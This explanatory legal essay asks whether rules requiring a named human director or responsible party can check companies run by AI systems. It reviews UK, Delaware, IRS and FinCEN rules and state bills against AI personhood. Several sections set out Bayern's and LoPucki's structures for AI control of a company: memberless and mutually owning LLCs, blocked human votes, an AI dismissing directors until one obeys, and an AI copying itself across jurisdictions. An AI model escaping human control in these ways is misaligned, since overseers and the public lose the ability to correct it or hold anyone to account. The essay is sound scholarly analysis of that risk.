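# Human director and responsible-party rules as a check on AI-controlled companies

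## Which people a company has to name, and what naming them can show

Human-director and responsible-party rules in company and tax law require a business to name a living person who runs it or answers for it. A company registry may require the name of a director, a tax authority the name of an individual who controls the money, and a bank the names of the people behind the account. These rules are older than AI systems capable of running a business. If software sets the prices, picks the suppliers and moves the funds, the name on a form might identify someone answerable for the business, or only someone who signed the form.

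A company is a person in law, but it can act only through people. Lawyers distinguish a natural person, meaning a living human being, from a legal person, meaning anything the law lets own property, make contracts and go to court. Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, quotes the classic English statement that a company is separate from its owners, from the House of Lords in 1897: "The company is at law a different person altogether from the subscribers", the subscribers being its founding shareholders. This separation protects owners, who usually lose no more than they invested if the company fails. Somebody must still sign the lease and approve the payroll, so company law treats what certain people do, in certain roles, as the company's own acts.

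Directors hold the central role in a corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs corporations formed in the US state of Delaware, a board of one or more directors manages the business or directs those who do. Officers, such as a president or treasurer, carry out the work. The bylaws or the board set their titles and duties, and one person may hold several offices. British law defines a director more loosely, as anyone "occupying the position of director, by whatever name called". According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, Parliament wanted the term to include "anybody who exercises real power within the company".

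The limited liability company, or LLC, is a more flexible American form, owned by its members. Under Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the members also run the business, with votes weighted by their share of the profits, unless their agreement gives that job to a manager. A member or manager need not be human, because the Act defines "person" to include partnerships, trusts and other companies.

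Every Delaware LLC also needs a registered agent to accept lawsuits and official mail on its behalf and pass them on. The agent can be a Delaware resident, another company or the LLC itself, and the role carries no say in the business. Under US federal tax rules, a responsible party is the individual a business names to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as the person who owns or effectively controls it. Under banking rules, a beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls a company, regardless of whose name is on the register.

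### One small company and its paperwork

Suppose Dana Reyes wants to sell posters online through a Delaware LLC, Tidemark Prints. She starts with the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Certificate of Formation of a Limited Liability Company* (2023), a short form with a $110 fee. It has spaces for the company's name, the registered agent's name and address, and the signature of an "authorized person", but none for a member or manager. Dana can sign it herself or pay a formation service to sign it. If the service signs, the public certificate may show a professional agent and someone else's signature, but not Dana's name.

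She must give one more name, which does not go on the certificate. The Delaware Code requires each LLC to give its registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of a "communications contact", a natural person authorized to receive the agent's messages. The contact may be a member, manager or employee.

If Dana had chosen a corporation, the public would learn more. The Delaware Code's *Corporation Franchise Tax* chapter requires an annual report with the names and addresses of all directors and the officer who signs it. Anyone may inspect the report, and an officer or director who knowingly makes a false statement in it commits perjury.

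A business then needs an Employer Identification Number (EIN), a federal tax number, to file returns and usually to open a bank account. According to the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees*, the applicant must give the name and taxpayer number of a responsible party, who must be a person rather than an entity unless the applicant is a government body. For a corporation, this is usually the principal officer. If several people qualify, the business chooses which one it wants the IRS to recognise. The IRS receives this name, but it does not appear on Delaware's register.

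The US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), explains in its *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) what information banks must collect about a company's owners and managers. Tidemark must identify to its bank every individual who owns 25% or more of it, directly or through other companies, plus one individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" it. That makes between one and five people. The bank collects each person's name, date of birth, address and identification number from whoever opens the account for Tidemark, who need not be one of the people identified.

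For a short time, the Corporate Transparency Act also required companies to report their beneficial owners directly to FinCEN. An interim rule exempted American companies in March 2025. In August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete what US persons had already reported. The final rule took effect on August 14, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (2026). For a business like Tidemark, the bank is now the main institution that asks who the beneficial owners are.

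In Britain much of this information is public. Setting up a company online costs £100 and usually takes a day, according to the UK government's guide, *Set up a private limited company*. The company must have at least one director, whose name appears on the register at Companies House. It must also report its "people with significant control", or PSCs, the British version of beneficial owners. *Summary guidance for companies* (2025) lists the main tests: holding more than 25% of the shares, more than 25% of the votes, or the right to appoint or remove most of the board. Someone who meets none of these tests but actually exercises "significant influence or control" also counts. The PSC register "can never be blank", according to the guidance, and is open to the public.

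One person can fill nearly all these roles. Dana can be Tidemark's only member, run it, sign its certificate and take its calls. She can also be listed as its responsible party with the IRS and as both owner and control person with its bank. If she lives in Delaware, she can be its registered agent too. A British founder can be both sole shareholder and sole director, though *When you need to verify your identity for Companies House* tells such founders to supply their identity code separately for each role.

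The same company can also divide the roles among several people and companies. Its member might be a holding company owned by Dana's uncle, and its manager might be a second company. A clerk at a formation service might sign the certificate, with the bookkeeper listed as the communications contact, the uncle as the responsible party, and a hired executive as the control person named to the bank. Each entry could be accurate, but someone who saw only one would have little idea who runs the business.

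### Nominees and controllers

The important distinction among these names is between a controller, whose decisions bind the company in practice, and a nominee, who holds a role but follows someone else's instructions. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, describes a nominee as an agent "acting upon instructions of a nominator", as quoted in Open Ownership's *How to capture information on nominees in beneficial ownership data*. A nominee director can attend meetings, sign resolutions and do everything else a director normally does, and still be a nominee, because the instructions come from someone else. The Nevis FSRC, the Caribbean island's financial regulator, states in *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024) that a nominee director is never the beneficial owner.

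The IRS uses "nominee" more narrowly, for someone with limited authority to act during a company's formation and little or no control over its assets. Such a nominee may handle the state paperwork but may not be named on the EIN application. FinCEN likewise tells companies not to give banks the names of "nominees" or "straw men". Nominees are therefore not unlawful in themselves, but they are a problem when a company names one where the authorities meant it to name a person who controls it.

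Delaware law makes it easy to hold a title without the power that normally goes with it. Under the Delaware Code, an LLC manager may delegate any or all of the job to others and remain the manager, and the people who take over the work do not become managers by doing so. The delegation is irrevocable if it is worded that way.

These definitions don't fit AI well. Nevis FSRC defines a nominee as someone who takes instructions from "another individual or legal person", and an AI system is neither. Delaware's delegation rule covers handing powers to "persons", and the definition of that term doesn't list software. A human who signs whatever an AI decides, with no other human behind the AI, therefore acts much like a nominee but has no nominator in the legal sense. On paper, that person may look like the controller, since nobody else with legal standing is giving orders.

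### Degrees of AI control

How much this matters depends on how much the AI does. John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller, whose work Watson summarises, start with today's AI, which helps humans decide, then look ahead to "self-driving" subsidiaries and finally to whole corporations with no human decision-makers. They rank these stages by how much of a business has no human in charge, but when reading a company's filings it is more useful to ask what the named human still does.

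At the lowest degree of AI control, the AI only advises. For example, it suggests that Tidemark raise the price of its large prints, and Dana thinks about it and says no. She controls the company, so a filing that names her is true in every sense.

At the next degree, the AI decides and Dana routinely approves. It drafts forty supplier orders a day and she clicks through them. She could refuse any of them, so she formally still has the power. Whether she really controls the business depends on whether she understands the orders, how often she turns one down, and whether the shop would survive a week if she stopped approving them. No form records these facts. This case is hard to judge and probably common, since approval can become a habit without anyone intending it.

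At the highest degree, the AI system holds Tidemark's passwords, places its orders, pays its bills and hires freelancers, while Dana only signs the documents that need a human signature. Tidemark is now an AI-controlled company, meaning that an AI system makes its business decisions, whoever appears in its filings.

Watson doubts that putting software in charge of a company is as radical a change as it sounds. She argues that boards have long had to act for the capital in the company rather than as they please, so the modern corporation was already close to being an autonomous system. She may well be right about how companies behave, but her argument is less helpful for naming rules, because a court can question and punish human directors, however constrained they are.

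The forms described above give a reader no way to tell that an AI runs a company, because they have spaces only for humans and, in some cases, legal entities. A PSC is "by definition an individual", according to the UK government's *Register of People with Significant Control* (2025), with exceptions only for bodies such as governments. The closest a British company could come to disclosing AI control is reporting that it has no PSC, which it must do if nobody meets any of the tests. An AI-run company with widely spread shares might truthfully report this, but so must an ordinary company whose shareholders each own too little to qualify, and the two statements would look alike.

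A small company would rarely have this gap, because anyone with more than 25% of the shares is a person with significant control (PSC), even if they never make a decision. Dana is Tidemark's sole owner, so her entry on the British register would be the same whether she ran the company or had forgotten about it.

Even when nobody owns 25% of a company, FinCEN requires American banks to identify one individual who controls it. FinCEN expects a high-level official who is responsible for how the organisation is run and has access to information about its daily operations, so someone who only signs documents does not qualify. An AI-controlled company would have to put a human actually in charge, go without a bank account, or name someone who does not actually run the company. The bank could not tell from its form alone that the last answer was wrong.

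In the weak sense, the filing contains nothing about AI but leads to a human who knows how the company works and can be made to explain it. This is a more realistic goal for such rules, and whether they meet it depends on who the human is.

### Four questions about the named human

Whether a naming rule acts as a check on an AI-controlled company depends on whether the company must name a human at all, whether that human is real, and whether anyone checks. It also depends on whether that human controls the company and bears the consequences when it breaks the law or cannot pay its debts.

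A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next. For example, Britain began requiring directors and PSCs to verify their identity in November 2025, and Companies House's *Why identity verification is good for business* (2025) describes the process as "designed solely to prove that people are who they say they are". A passport can settle the second question, but it provides no evidence about the third.

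Delaware requires a company's communications contact to be a natural person, but that person need not control the company. Suppose the AI now runs Tidemark entirely and the contact is Sam, the part-time bookkeeper. Sam meets the requirement, and the Delaware Code also makes registered agents follow state regulations on verifying the identity of such contacts. But Sam decides nothing, and the duty to name a contact does not make Sam liable for anything Tidemark does. If the AI fills the shop with pirated artwork, a photographer who tracks Sam down will reach someone who can take a message but did not choose the artwork.

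Sam could instead be the sole director of a British company, for a small annual fee, with the AI still in charge. Sam would pass the identity check and still decide nothing. But the fourth answer would no longer be a plain no, because *Set up a private limited company* warns directors that they remain legally responsible for the company's records, accounts and performance even when they hire others to help.

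## The view that a named human makes a company answerable

Supporters of human-only rules would see some use even in a director like Sam, who decides nothing. If the company cheats its customers, investigators can find Sam's name on the public register, and Sam can't send them to the software instead.

They argue that if a company has to name a human, investigators can find that person, lawyers can question them under oath, and a court can punish them. Anyone who knows this before signing has a reason to watch the software closely or to turn the job down. Terjesen and Ryall (2026), in *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, rely on the second and third of these points, that behind a company are natural persons whom lawyers can question, courts can hold liable and prosecutors can charge. Ohio state representative Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored one of the bills described below,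 told Kaste (2026), in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*, that "it is the human responsible before the court."

Even people who are open to some legal status for AI accept part of this view. Lawrence Solum, a legal scholar who wrote about AI personhood three decades ago, told Kaste that the law could let AI systems own shares and be sued, but he would not hold today's models criminally liable because they lack the capacities of a moral person. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, thinks courts may one day have to separate what an AI did from what its user did. A human director is much easier to bring to court than a model spread across the cloud, and Forrest asks how anyone would put such a model on trial.

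The last step, that punishment improves behaviour, depends on how likely punishment is. Suppose Sam earns £500 a year for signing and would lose £100,000 if the company got into serious trouble. If Sam puts the risk at one in a thousand each year, the expected loss is £100 and the job seems worth taking. At one in a hundred, the expected loss is £1,000, and a careful person would refuse unless supervising the AI could reduce the risk enough. Authorities therefore need to pursue signatories often enough that others take the risk seriously.

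### Britain's objection to companies as directors

The British government used similar reasoning against another kind of non-human director, a company that sits on another company's board. In *Corporate Transparency and Register Reform* (2020), the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy consulted on how to apply a ban on corporate directors that Parliament had passed in 2015 but ministers had not yet brought into force. At the time, a company needed only one human director and could fill its other board seats with companies.

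The department saw two harms in corporate directors. They could obscure who owned a company and "provide a screen behind which to conduct illicit activity", and they could weaken the way companies are run "by preventing individual accountability". Together these harms cover most of the chain, since they make it harder to find a human and to hold that human to account.

The department cited a 2014 government impact assessment on opaque arrangements involving directors as evidence of the harm. The consultation paper explains well enough how a corporate director could hide someone, but it describes no case in which one hid a crime and does not estimate how often this happens, so it gives little idea of how much wrongdoing a ban would prevent. Its main figures concern the burden of a ban. Around 33,000 companies had a corporate director, and at least two-thirds of them would already qualify for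 the department's proposed exception.

Ministers never wanted a total ban, because corporate directors have legitimate uses. A parent company with a seat on a subsidiary's board can send a lawyer to one meeting and an engineer to the next. Corporate directors also help with joint ventures and save paperwork, since the subsidiary doesn't have to register a new director whenever someone at the parent changes jobs.

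In 2014 the government considered exceptions for companies listed on stock markets, large corporate groups, charities and the trustee companies that run pension funds. Most of the 41 responses favoured an exception for listed companies, which already had to meet high standards of openness. Many doubted that being large or part of a group made a company more transparent, and some questioned how much charities had to disclose. Respondents proposed seven more categories, including insurance-market members and start-up investors. The government worried that the list would keep growing and become hard for businesses to follow.

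In March 2015 the UK government proposed a simpler test, under which a company could be a director if all its own directors were humans and their details appeared on a public register in its home country. Of 58 respondents, 45 thought this struck the right balance. The 2020 proposal kept the first condition and replaced the second with identity checks by Companies House before the appointment. The same conditions would apply to foreign companies.

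The proposal also barred chains of corporate directors. If company D sat on the board of company C, D could have no corporate directors of its own, and C could not be a director of any other British company. C would have to take reasonable steps to check D's board, and confirm every year that it believed D had only human directors. An investigator who found a corporate director would then need to check only that company's board to find a human with a verified identity.

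The pension funds' replies give some indirect support to the last step in the argument. Respondents said that one benefit of a corporate director was reduced "liability exposure for experts" who advised the funds. Professionals evidently consider personal liability before they accept a seat, as defenders of human-only rules suppose. The replies also suggest that some good candidates would turn down a seat if they were personally liable.

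The consultation paper does not mention AI. Its test is whether a human is ultimately answerable for the company, and a human who copies an AI's decisions into the minutes would pass.

### What the American bills forbid

Most of the rules that American state legislators have written about AI itself deny AI systems legal personhood. Legislators in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022, and four states have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (September 2026), a commentary that opposes them.

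*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on all these bills, traces the early ones mainly to a reaction against the "rights of nature" movement rather than to concern about accountability. That movement wants rivers and other natural objects to count as legal persons. Idaho's 2022 law accordingly denies personhood to AI along with environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law bars government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for a similar list. Later sponsors have also cited religion, child safety and the fear that companies will blame their software.

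That last fear is the one relevant to this argument. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard introduced his bill by saying that AI should "not replace human responsibility", according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026). In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors mention companies that have appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives. Their bill, now law, excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the definition of "person" throughout the state code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, but corporations can still be persons.

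Claggett's proposal, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, goes further. Under the bill, an AI system may not "be designated, appointed, or serve as any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and any attempt to appoint one is void. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* uses almost the same words. The table covers the main measures.

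| Measure | Operative rule | Express ban on company office? | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | No personhood for AI | No | Law |
| North Dakota, 2023 | No legal personhood for AI | No | Law |
| Utah, 2024 | Government may not grant or recognise AI personhood | No | Law; court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee HB 849 / SB 837 | "Person" excludes AI, software and machines | No | Law since April 2026 |
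| Ohio HB 469 | No personhood, property or company office for AI | Yes | In House committee; last listed hearing November 2025 |
| Missouri HB 1746 / 1769 | Much the same as Ohio | Yes | Died May 2026 |
| Wisconsin AB 959 | No legal rights or company office for AI | Yes | Not enacted |
| Oklahoma HB 3546 | No personhood for AI | No | Passed House, died in Senate in 2026 |
| Missouri HB 2286; Washington and South Carolina bills | Utah's rule, with a list of 11 kinds of non-person | No | Not enacted by September 2026 |

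None of the four laws in force mentions company office, but they could still keep an AI out of any post that company law reserves for a "person". The three bills with an express ban have all stalled or failed, though not always because legislators disliked them. A Missouri committee approved the state's bill 10 to 0 and heard no opposition, according to the official summary, the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*. The legal site Ungovr attributes the defeat of Missouri's broader AI bills to fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal broadband money and to pressure from the Trump administration to leave AI to federal regulators.

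Oklahoma's bill passed the House 94 to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but died in the Senate. Maynard may try again. He told High Plains Public Radio (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states*, 2026) that he did not expect trouble with the White House, partly because none of his AI bills sought to regulate how businesses use AI. An Oklahoma company could therefore have let an AI run everything under his bill, as long as no one claimed the AI was a legal person.

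### Following an AI without appointing one

The Ohio bill has the same gap, despite its stronger wording. If Dana sets up Tidemark in Ohio and names her AI system as its manager, the bill voids the appointment. If she instead names herself and does whatever the AI recommends, the bill voids nothing, because she has appointed only a human.

The best textual argument for reading the bill as a ban on AI decisions, and so for stretching it to cover Dana, is that it forbids an AI to "serve as" a manager or in a "similar role". An AI that places all the orders and makes all the payments arguably fills such a role whatever its title. But the only consequence the section provides is to cancel a purported appointment, and Dana made none. Other sections are also written on the assumption that people will use AI to run things. They cover harm from an AI's "recommendation" and assign to a responsible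 person the assets that an AI has "managed". The drafters evidently wanted to settle who answers for AI decisions rather than to stop them.

AI Frontiers' commentators point out the same gap in the personhood laws. Those laws leave open whether non-persons can run a corporation, so someone might set up a company and have AI agents run it.

Defenders reply that a human who follows an AI is responsible for the result. Claggett told the Ohio Capital Journal that he wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind" (*What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). His bill makes the AI's "owner or user" responsible for any harm it causes, directly or indirectly, whether or not they used it as intended. Owners must also supervise any AI that could foreseeably affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to do so may count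 as negligence. Missouri's version adds that any attempt to "shift blame solely onto an AI system" is void.

On this view it doesn't matter much that Dana made no decisions. If a customer's lawyer asks her why Tidemark sold pirated artwork and she says she has no idea, her ignorance is evidence that she failed to supervise. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, also supports this view on practical grounds. He told Ohio Capital Journal that the bill would close a loophole that could let a company deploy an AI, allow it to cause harm and then disclaim responsibility for its "AI agent".

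The Ohio bill would often let a company answer in court instead of the human Claggett promises. It defines an "owner" as any natural person, corporation or other legal entity that controls or operates an AI system. If Tidemark operates the AI, then Tidemark is an owner, and the customer can sue a company that may have no money. Missouri's definition of a "deployer" is equally broad.

To reach the people behind Tidemark, a customer might have to persuade a court to "pierce the corporate veil", which means making a company's owners or controllers pay its debts. The Ohio bill allows this if someone deliberately left an AI-related company short of money to avoid paying damages, used a corporate structure to hide or deflect liability, or directly controlled the AI's development, use or risks while sheltering behind layers of companies. This could well cover Dana if she owned Tidemark and deliberately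 kept it short of money. Sam would be harder to reach because he owns and controls nothing. Directors also have duties under ordinary company law, and courts have punished passive directors for neglecting them, but those duties do not come from the AI bills.

Critics doubt that the bills add much accountability. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that existing law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm, and that ruling out liability for the AI does not make the company's liability any clearer. TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, told Ohio legislators that product liability law already covers negligent or defective design. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University disagreed, arguing that this law generally doesn't treat software as a product. If he is right, the bill could make a difference to developers, though less to the director of a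 company that uses their software.

It is harder to say how harshly the law should treat a human whose AI disobeys. Forrest compares the problem to cases in which employees break their company's rules and commit a crime. Courts already distinguish the worker from the employer in such cases. If they did the same for AI, Dana might escape some of the blame by showing that she had told the system to obey the law. Claggett's bill gives her no such excuse as the AI's user. Missouri's bill offered a partial one by freeing deployers who followed recognised risk-management standards from criminal liability and punitive damages, even after gross negligence. This would give companies a strong reason to supervise their AI, but a human with the right procedures on file would have much less to fear from signing.

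## The view that an AI can control a company with a token human or none

Some legal scholars argue that American law already allows a company with no human at all. On their reading, a founder can set up an LLC, bind it to follow an AI system and then leave. Where the law requires a human, they expect the AI to hire one who follows its instructions. If they are right, requiring a company to name a human will do little to stop a founder with good legal advice from handing control to an AI.

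### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, set out the basic idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). Bitcoin had recently made it possible for a program to receive and spend money without a bank account in anyone's name. Bayern imagined software that runs a network of vending machines, pays people in bitcoin to refill them and checks that they have done it. Such a program could hold money in practice, but it could not legally own it, sign a lease or sue a supplier. An LLC can do all three, so Bayern looked for a way to put the program in charge of one.

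Bayern restates the method's four steps in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). Dana would first form Tidemark as an LLC with herself as the only member. She would then adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that sets an LLC's internal rules, under which Tidemark does whatever the AI decides. Next she would transfer to Tidemark the computers the AI runs on and any rights she holds in its software. Finally, she would resign as a member, leaving Tidemark with no owner and nobody inside it who could overrule the AI. Tidemark could still rent a warehouse or sue a customer who didn't pay.

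In Bayern's method, the LLC is the legal person, and its operating agreement gives legal effect to what the software decides. Bayern does not claim that the AI itself becomes a person. The software need not be intelligent, as long as a court can verify its output. State laws against AI personhood may therefore not stop the method. Tidemark would sue in its own name, so its AI would never ask a court to recognise it as a person.

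The first and third steps are uncontroversial, since one person can form an LLC and an LLC can own a computer. The second is a little less certain. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has argued that a contract that defers to an algorithm may be too indefinite for a court to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that a drafter can make this one as precise as necessary. Bayern (2019) points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that businesses already pay some owners by formulas that software calculates and no human follows in detail.

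Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model text, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Under that Act, an LLC dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Taken alone, this rule would dissolve Tidemark about three months after Dana left.

Bayern's answer depends on the difference between mandatory rules, which bind every LLC, and default rules, which apply only if the operating agreement doesn't replace them. The uniform Act's list of mandatory rules includes a member's right to ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud or oppression, but not the 90-day rule. Dana's agreement could therefore change ninety days to ninety years, or delete the limit. New York's statute is more explicit, because it gives a memberless LLC 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating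 agreement".

The text supports Bayern's view that an agreement can change the period, but it is less clear that a judge would let one abolish it for a company whose founder never intended it to have members again. Bayern's own example of an ordinary memberless LLC is a family company whose last parent has died and whose children have thirty days to take over. A rule written for such temporary gaps need not allow a permanent one, and Bayern conceded in 2014 that leaving the 90-day rule off the list might have been an oversight. Delaware's 2026 draft bill for AI-managed companies would prevent a permanent gap by dissolving any such company that lost its member.

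### Two companies that own each other, or a thousand powerless members

A variant avoids the 90-day rule. Dana forms two LLCs, Tidemark and Ebb, and gives both the same agreement to follow the AI. Tidemark admits Ebb as a member, Ebb admits Tidemark, and Dana resigns from both. Each company now has exactly one member, so the 90-day period never begins. American corporate law normally stops a subsidiary from voting shares in its parent, but Bayern notes that the typical LLC statute has no such rule. This version therefore has firmer support in the statutes than the memberless one, although a judge could still object to its purpose.

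Another variant keeps humans in the company but takes away their power. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, strangers around the world who each receive a small sum for joining. Any new business decision or change to the operating agreement needs 990 votes. The founder pays 20 members a little extra to vote no on everything, which leaves at most 980 votes in favour, so the AI carries on under the original agreement. Four friends who support the project could get much the same result by requiring a unanimous vote to overrule the AI and promising one another not to seek dissolution.

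This version may cause the most trouble for a rule that relies on names. Tidemark could give the authorities 1,000 genuine names and addresses, and an investigator could interview them all without finding anyone who had ever made a decision for the company. Bayern also mentions the cruder option of running a memberless company and falsely naming someone as its member. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider would have to discover the arrangement and then prove it.

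Only one state would need to accept any of these structures. American courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs, so an LLC that is valid where it was formed can usually do business elsewhere under the same internal rules.

### LoPucki's algorithmic entities

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, took up the idea in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and was alarmed by it. LoPucki defines an algorithmic entity as a legal entity in which an algorithm makes the decisions without human participation. A human may have written the algorithm but must no longer be able to modify it. LoPucki doubts that the statutes permit an LLC with no members, but thinks a pair of LLCs that own each other would probably work in all or nearly all states, because LLC statutes generally let one company be a member of another.

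Bayern had assumed that a corporation could not work this way, because corporation statutes require a board of natural persons, but LoPucki disagrees. Under Delaware law, a board manages a corporation "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the corporation's certificate. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate gives it no board and makes BA 230 LLC its manager. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter.

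The experiment is good evidence that the registry won't stop such a company, but we can't infer from a registry's acceptance of a document how a judge would treat it. Not all scholars read the law as LoPucki does. According to the law review article *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, current law requires corporate managers to be natural persons and lets legal persons manage only other kinds of firm.

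LoPucki finds similar openings in other business forms. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, which many states follow, shareholders can agree to abolish the board, and the only shareholder can be another company. The partners in a partnership can also be companies.

Foreign law was less permissive. LoPucki examined eight jurisdictions, including Germany, India and the Cayman Islands, and found none that allowed a company without members. But all eight let other companies be the members, and six had at least one business form in which two companies could own each other or were only weakly prohibited from doing so. Several also required a human representative, but often gave that person little to decide. An Indian limited liability partnership, for example, must designate human partners, who file its documents and are liable for its penalties. To LoPucki, only Swiss and Chinese law seemed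 to call for independent judgment from the human.

Where the law requires a human director, LoPucki expects the AI to control one. A company that holds most of a Delaware corporation's shares can remove a director at any time by written consent, without notice. If the AI runs that company, it can replace directors until it finds one who cooperates. LoPucki acknowledges that the law in nearly every country requires directors to act in the company's interests rather than obey a shareholder. Many obey anyway, and some offer to do so for a fee.

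A hired director carries one risk for the AI's founder. LoPucki discusses a similar arrangement, in which a human holds the shares and follows the algorithm's instructions, and observes that the human might disobey or might find out who is giving the orders and tell someone. A hired director such as Sam could likewise call the police. This provides a modest form of accountability that a pair of LLCs with no human in them would lack.

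### Why LoPucki expects reform to fail

LoPucki thinks competition between governments would defeat any attempt to ban algorithmic entities. A business can register almost anywhere, operate almost anywhere else and remain under the company law of the place where it registered. Registration fees and related taxes supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. A state that imposed unwelcome rules would lose registrations, and the revenue from them, to one that didn't. LoPucki therefore expects a race to "no meaningful regulation at all".

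An algorithmic entity could move to a more permissive jurisdiction by forming a new company there, selling its assets to that company and dissolving the old one. It could do this without moving any computers. It could also copy itself into several jurisdictions in advance. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. If an AI had a company in each, one would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be about 65%. In practice legislatures copy one another, so the bans would tend to pass or fail together and the chance would be lower.

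The recent state bills against AI personhood count somewhat against LoPucki's argument, since some legislators evidently care about more than registration fees. But a ban in Ohio would not stop Delaware from chartering AI-controlled companies. The argument is strongest for the few places that earn a large share of their income from registrations, and a ban would most need the cooperation of those places.

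Enforcement would also require someone to notice that no human was in control. LoPucki wrote in 2018 that most states did not ask who owned a company when they registered it, so they had no ownership information to give the police. A federal bill to collect this information had been before Congress for nine years, and LoPucki gave it little chance. Congress later passed the Corporate Transparency Act, but the Treasury has permanently exempted American companies, so much of this information is again not collected. New York has its own reporting law, the first by any state according to Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?*, but it covers only LLCs and uses the federal Act's definition of a reporting company.

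Ownership records could help especially against the paired LLCs. If Tidemark names Ebb as its owner and Ebb names Tidemark, an official who sees both entries will know that something is odd. LoPucki accepts that circular ownership is easier to discover where governments keep such records, though it can have an innocent explanation, such as managers protecting their own jobs.

The banking rules are another obstacle, because neither Tidemark nor Ebb would have a controlling individual to name. Unless the two companies could operate on cryptocurrency, as Bayern's vending machines did, a founder who used a gap in the LLC statutes might have to lie to a bank about who controls them.

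### Does removing the human make AI more dangerous?

Bayern argues that software can already do almost anything a company can do if one willing human cooperates, so removing that human adds little risk. LoPucki thinks that removing the human adds a great deal of risk.

Part of LoPucki's case is that a company would give a program a lawful identity that businesspeople recognise. Without a company, the program could encrypt people's files and collect ransoms in bitcoin, but it would struggle to spend the money on property or deal with legitimate businesses. It could invent a human identity, but that would be a crime, and the lie could always be discovered. With a company, it could send a different employee to every meeting without arousing suspicion.

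LoPucki also argues that an AI might lack the limits that restrain people. Even an unscrupulous person would usually stop short of some acts, and most people fear prison. An AI could also copy itself into a new company far more quickly than a criminal could recruit a trustworthy partner. LoPucki therefore expects algorithmic entities to do best at first in crime and terrorism, where being hard to catch and impossible to punish gives them the greatest advantage over human-run companies. This forecast assumes that people will want to launch such entities.

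LoPucki's reply to Bayern gives some support to human-only rules because it treats a human's conscience and fear of punishment as real restraints. But those restraints work best when the human can stop the AI. If the AI can dismiss a director at once, the director may be frightened enough to resign, but the AI can then hire another.

The two also differ over the founder's liability. LoPucki suggests that someone could give an AI a broad goal, such as making as much money as possible, and surrender control before the AI broke the law. Prosecutors might then be unable to prove that the founder intended the crime, though they might still prove recklessness. Bayern points out that an LLC doesn't protect people from liability for their own wrongs, and that a designer who releases an unreasonably dangerous system could be liable for negligence. Both could be right, since negligence doesn't require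 intent. A photographer might win damages from Dana for releasing an AI that sells pirated artwork, even if a prosecutor couldn't convict her of piracy.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay introduced the possibility of AI-run companies to a scientific audience in "Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law", a 2023 essay in the journal *Science*. An article at the news site Technical.ly describes how an LLC can lose its last human owner by accident, for example if all the partners die. Legislators probably weren't thinking of AI when they allowed for LLCs without owners, but this could allow an AI to operate one. The article proposes teaching AI systems to obey the law as one remedy.

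That would make the software the safeguard, instead of a human who answers for it. It could help with a founder who means well and loses track of a company. It would help much less against the criminals who worry LoPucki, because they could choose an AI without the training or try to remove the training.

### Scherer's objections and Bayern's reply

The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks that courts would reject the memberless LLC. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), he relies partly on statutory definitions, such as New York's, which defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". Scherer argues that an LLC with no persons is no longer an LLC, and that an operating agreement can't preserve something that has stopped existing. The statutes also repeatedly assign management to members or managers, which suggests that legislators expected somebody to fill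 those roles. New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which Scherer calls a "legislative Freudian slip" and a powerful sign that legislators meant humans to have ultimate control.

A broader argument is that judges sometimes refuse to apply a statute's literal words if the result would be absurd. On this view, law exists to order human affairs, and a legislature that wanted to let software own property and employ people would surely have said so rather than leave one item off a list of mandatory rules.

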